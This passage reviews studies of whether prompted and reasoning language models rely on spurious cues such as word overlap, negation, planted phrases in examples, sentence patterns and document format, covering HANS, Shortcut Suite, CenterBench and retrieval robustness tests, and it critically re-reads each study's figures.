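The LLMs in the previous section had all trained on data that contained a cue, but a prompted model needs no such training. A model that never trained on MultiNLI hasn't learned from it that shared words go with entailment. If it does well on HANS, it may have avoided the cue only because its training data didn't contain it.

Cues can still reach a prompted model by other routes. The model may have learned from ordinary text that sentences with many words in common usually agree. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, can include old labelled datasets. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the instruction-tuning data for the open model OLMo 2 includes a version of SNLI. Solved examples in the prompt may also contain cues.

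### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran what seems to be the first broad test of prompted models in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* Their collection, Shortcut Suite, covers six cues. They took 3,000 pairs from HANS for each of its three heuristics. For the other three cues, they altered 3,000 MultiNLI pairs by adding a negated truism such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis, repeating an irrelevant phrase five times, or rewriting the premise in biblical English.

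They tested eight models with zero-shot and few-shot prompts, each with and without a request to reason step by step before answering. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt adds solved examples, in this case three chosen at random from MultiNLI.

The table averages their results over the three HANS heuristics. Each cell gives accuracy on entailments followed by accuracy on non-entailments. BERT-base, fine-tuned on MultiNLI in the original HANS study, scored 97 / 12 by this measure.

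| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 / 85 | 94 / 88 | 96 / 85 |
| Gemini-Pro | 83 / 65 | 95 / 53 | 70 / 70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65 / 61 | 94 / 24 | 73 / 57 |
| Mistral-7B | 54 / 82 | 77 / 63 | 77 / 72 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69 / 43 | 100 / 3 | 72 / 47 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98 / 16 | 92 / 24 | 55 / 58 |

GPT-4 did far better than BERT. With a zero-shot prompt, it got every non-entailed overlap pair right, 74% of the subsequence pairs, and 80% of the constituent pairs. Its errors still leaned towards entailment, but the gap between the two halves of the test was 12 points, compared with BERT's 85. Llama-2-13B behaved much like BERT, although nobody had fine-tuned it on MultiNLI for this test.

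A model can score high on HANS's non-entailments without resisting the cue. HANS counts "neutral" as non-entailment, so a model that overuses "neutral" will look robust. This probably explains Mistral-7B's 82% on non-entailments with a zero-shot prompt, since it got only 54% of the entailments right. Yuan and colleagues found that it also chose "neutral" too often on ordinary MultiNLI pairs.

### Why did examples make things worse?

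Adding three solved examples made several models predict entailment more often. GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailments fell from 61% to 24%, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 43% to 3%. The smallest model, ChatGLM3-6B, predicted entailment for every HANS pair.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models learned biases from the examples in the prompt. The models are very unlikely to have learned the word-overlap bias this way. McCoy and colleagues found full overlap in only about 0.6% of MultiNLI training pairs, so three random examples would include such a pair less than 2% of the time. The examples may instead have made the models favour one label, or triggered behaviour learned during instruction tuning.

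The team also gave GPT-3.5 examples from the challenge sets themselves. Their figures mostly contradict their description of the result as still worse than zero-shot prompting. Average accuracy on HANS was 72% with these examples, 63% with none and 59% with the MultiNLI examples. Only two of the six HANS scores were lower than with no examples.

Examples can help a different kind of model, one without instruction tuning. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models of this kind. With no examples, the models did poorly on HANS and most other inference tests. One example helped a lot, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The models probably needed examples to identify the task, which a chat model can do from the instructions.

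### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that asking for step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on cues. One of their main examples is Llama-2-13B, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose by 41 points. But its accuracy on entailments fell by about as much as its accuracy on non-entailments rose, so although the model became less biased, its average accuracy on HANS stayed at 57%.

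GPT-4's average was about 90% with all four prompts. Its individual scores are less precise than the size of the test sets implies. With three of the four prompts, every GPT-4 score on HANS is a multiple of 1/150, so the team seems to have used 150 examples per score instead of 1,500. A score of 75% would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Mistral-7B improved more clearly, from an average of 68% to 75%, while Gemini-Pro fell from 74% to 70%.

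Some written explanations show how the reasoning goes wrong. In one, the model restated the premise "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" as doctors believing that the managers had introduced the bankers, and then concluded that the managers had done so.

The team also scored the explanations for consistency, using an inference model to look for contradictions between steps. Only 11% of GPT-4's explanations for the non-entailed overlap pairs were scored as consistent, even though all the answers were right. The measure may give low scores to good explanations, because a correct explanation of why two sentences differ has to put conflicting statements side by side.

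### Are larger models more reliant on cues?

Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger LLMs rely more on cues with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts that don't ask for reasoning. The few-shot results for Llama 2 support this, with average accuracy on HANS non-entailments falling from 56% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 24% for the 13-billion one and 3% for the 70-billion one. But with zero-shot prompts, the figures were 37%, 16% and 43%, so the largest model did best.

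Results for Llama 3 are also mixed. On non-entailed constituent pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 40% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 11%. With step-by-step reasoning, they scored 69% and 72%.

### Negation and other irrelevant phrases

In the negation test, adding a phrase like "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, even though the phrase doesn't change the correct label. The drop could come from the negation word or from the oddness of the extra phrase. The test with repeated phrases helps to separate these two causes, because phrases like "and red is red" contain no negation.

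| Added to the end of the hypothesis | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini-Pro | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.3% | 64.7% | 72.7% | 60.3% |
| A phrase without negation, five times | 71.2% | 50.7% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| One phrase with negation | 58.3% | 51.5% | 65.2% | 56.6% |

The first and last rows are for zero-shot prompts with step-by-step reasoning. The middle row seems to be as well, because each model's average over all tested positions nearly matches its score with that prompt. Negation lowered GPT-4's accuracy more than the other phrases did, and Yuan and colleagues also saw GPT-4 answer "contradiction" more often. For the other three models, phrases without negation lowered accuracy about as much as negation did, or more, so their problem seems to be distraction rather than a link between "not" and contradiction.

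The biblical premises lowered GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy to 70.0%. The biblical style wasn't correlated with any label, so this result tests how GPT-4 handles unfamiliar style, not whether it relies on a style cue. Some of the rewriting may also have changed the meaning of the premises.

### Cues in the prompt's examples

A prompt can also contain a cue that is new to the model. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 and OPT models four solved examples. They added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the end of the examples with one label, then to the test texts with the other label. The table shows how many points of accuracy the OPT models lost.

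| Model | SST-2 (films) | MR (films) | CR (products) | OLID (offensive posts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 | 20.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 | 25.1 |
| OPT-13B | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 | 32.2 |

The models must have connected the added sentence with the label, because adding it only to the examples usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and adding it only to the test texts changed it by less than four. A single irrelevant word had a smaller effect than the sentence, lowering OPT-13B's accuracy by 15 to 24 points. Examples in a Shakespearean or biblical style also misled the models.

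Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such cues. OPT-13B did lose the most on three of the datasets, but it lost the least on product reviews, and the three smaller models show no clear trend.

Their most surprising result was that, in prompts with eight examples, marking one example did more harm than marking four. A single marked example is very weak evidence of a rule, so the models may instead have copied the label of the example most similar to the test text. GPT-2 and OPT are old models without instruction tuning, so current LLMs may behave differently.

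### Newer scores and a comparison with encoders

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested a fine-tuned BERT-base and a prompted GPT-4o on the same two datasets. In the next table, the RoBERTa-large figures come from Bhargava and colleagues (2021) and the GPT-4 figures from Shortcut Suite. The second row is for BERT trained with a product of experts, using the cues that *UNMASK* found automatically.

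| Model | Fine-tuned on MultiNLI | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | yes | 84% | 52% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | yes | 84% | 64% |
| RoBERTa-large | yes | 90% | 80–82% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | no | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | no | 86% | 90% |

GPT-4o scored 30 points higher than BERT-base on HANS, but no higher than RoBERTa-large, an encoder from 2019. RoBERTa's training data made the test harder for it, because the overlap rule usually works on that data. But RoBERTa also learned what the labels mean from the data and saw some counterexamples to the rule, which made the test easier.

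BERT again shows a strong bias toward answering "entailment". Min, Yang and Wein report that their model gave this answer for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Given its overall score of 52%, it got about 97% of the entailments right and about 7% of the non-entailments. They give no such breakdown for GPT-4o.

GPT-4's higher score doesn't mean it was better than GPT-4o, because the two studies used different prompts and samples. These choices can change scores a great deal. GPT-3.5 scored 57% on MultiNLI with Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot prompt, but 89% in an earlier study that Min, Yang and Wein cite.

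In the same study, giving GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning alongside the text raised its HANS score from 82% to 87% but lowered its MultiNLI score from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made GPT-4o more likely to reject an entailment. This helps on HANS, where small differences often matter, but hurts elsewhere.

Word overlap may still affect newer models on other inference tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs tend to be less accurate when the premise and hypothesis are longer and share fewer words. It measures overlap with Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. Longer sentences usually need more edits, so this measure can't fully separate overlap from length.

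HANS scores are hard to find for the leading models of 2026 and for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. This may be partly because developers stopped using such tests. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 was the only major LLM whose developers had reported an inference score at its release.

### Were the tests in the training data?

HANS has been public since 2019, so a model might do well on it because its training data included the test. Madaan and colleagues checked for this in two Llama-style models they had trained themselves, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each test example, they calculated the share of its tokens that were part of an eight-token sequence also found in the pretraining data. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on examples with few or no matches.

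They found almost no matches for HANS. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI matched, probably because the premises come from public sources, but the matches didn't raise the models' scores.

The result is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, whose training data isn't public. The method could also miss an indirect advantage. BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on other sentences from the same 30 templates. An LLM could gain in the same way without having seen the exact test sentences, so newly written tests are a better safeguard.

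### A new grammar test with reasoning models

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) presents such a test, CenterBench. It uses sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six levels of nesting. Each plausible sentence has a counterpart with the same structure but an unlikely meaning, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

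The cue here is plausibility rather than word overlap. A model could guess that the cat meowed without following the grammar, but it would have to follow the grammar to work out that the waiter delivered mail. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy at the deepest level, with reasoning mode off and on.

| Questions | Off, plausible | Off, implausible | On, plausible | On, implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
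| Easy | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Hard | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

On easy questions, which ask who did what, reasoning reduced the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3. On medium questions, which ask for the number of entities or what "the entity that was chased" did, there was almost no gap without reasoning, but with it the gap was 9 to 18 points at every nesting depth. For sentences with a single nested clause, reasoning lowered accuracy on implausible sentences from 95.0% to 82.5%.

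The written reasoning gives some idea of why. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected an odd relationship that the grammar clearly stated. In others, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 counted the entities correctly but then abandoned the correct answer. Reasoning also helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, the opposite of its effect on Claude for easy questions.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two versions of a sentence use different nouns and verbs. Verbs such as "neighed at" and "echolocated" may be difficult for reasons other than plausibility. Madhusudan and colleagues also ran the reasoning models only once per question and the others ten times.

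### Sentence patterns tied to a subject area

Shaib and colleagues studied a subtler cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. When they asked for the same facts using a pattern from another kind, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the 1-billion-parameter model, from 92% to 51% for the 7-billion one and from 94% to 40% for the 13-billion one.

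Some words in the pattern had little effect on the models' accuracy. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern left accuracy between 90% and 93%. Replacing words at random lowered it to between 13% and 24%, so the pattern alone wasn't enough for high accuracy.

However, the training sentences were deliberately vague. One pattern linked a place to a country only with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The pattern is the only sign of which fact such a sentence is about, so relying on it was not clearly a mistake.

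The team also tested released models with prompts from an instruction-tuning collection. On reworded tweet-sentiment prompts, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% and GPT-4o's fell from 69% to 36% when the pattern belonged to another subject area. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both cases.

These drops are hard to interpret because of how Shaib and colleagues defined the two conditions. A prompt counted as familiar for an item if the model answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if the model answered wrongly. A model will naturally do worse on rewordings of prompts it has already failed. They call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they couldn't confirm what those models had trained on. They tested no reasoning models.

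### Style and format in retrieved documents

Many LLM systems search for documents and include them in the prompt, so the style or format of a document could affect the answer. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, changed such features while trying to preserve the meaning. They measured the robustness rate, the share of questions on which the model was either right both before and after the change or wrong both before and after it.

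The next table gives results for Mistral-7B on questions it could also answer without a document, using only documents that contained the answer.

| Change to the document | Robustness rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler style | 85.0% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| More complex style | 87.4% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Sentences in reverse order | 89.3% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| HTML format | 87.0% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
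| Link to Twitter as the source | 93.6% | 2.7% | 3.7% |

A simpler style changed whether the answer was right for 15% of the questions, but about as many answers improved as got worse, so overall accuracy did not fall. HTML, however, lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 65.2%.

This failure differs from BERT's on HANS because the cue doesn't point to a particular wrong answer. Even if it did, the robustness rate wouldn't show it, since a model that is always wrong would also have a perfect rate.

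To compare larger models, Yang and colleagues collected cases that both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had failed on. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less robust on these cases than DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on.

| Feature changed | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.5% | 84.5% |
| Source | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Sentence order | 95.6% | 83.3% |
| Format | 94.0% | 87.0% |
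| Metadata | 96.5% | 87.5% |

"Source" here means that an LLM had paraphrased the document. Reasoning might make a model more sensitive to these features, but it might also just make its answers more variable. A model's robustness rate also falls if it sometimes answers differently when given the same document twice.

Larger models were generally more robust. In the Qwen2.5 family, robustness tended to rise from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, but it fell at 72 billion for style, source and sentence order.

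Training on altered documents helped more. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on over 30,000 examples, pairing the correct answer with both the original and the altered document. Its robustness to style on the difficult cases rose from 10.0% to 96.5%. On a second test with different questions and documents from the web, it rose only from 87.5% to 88.5%. Training the model to prefer the right answer over a wrong one raised robustness on that test to 94.5%.
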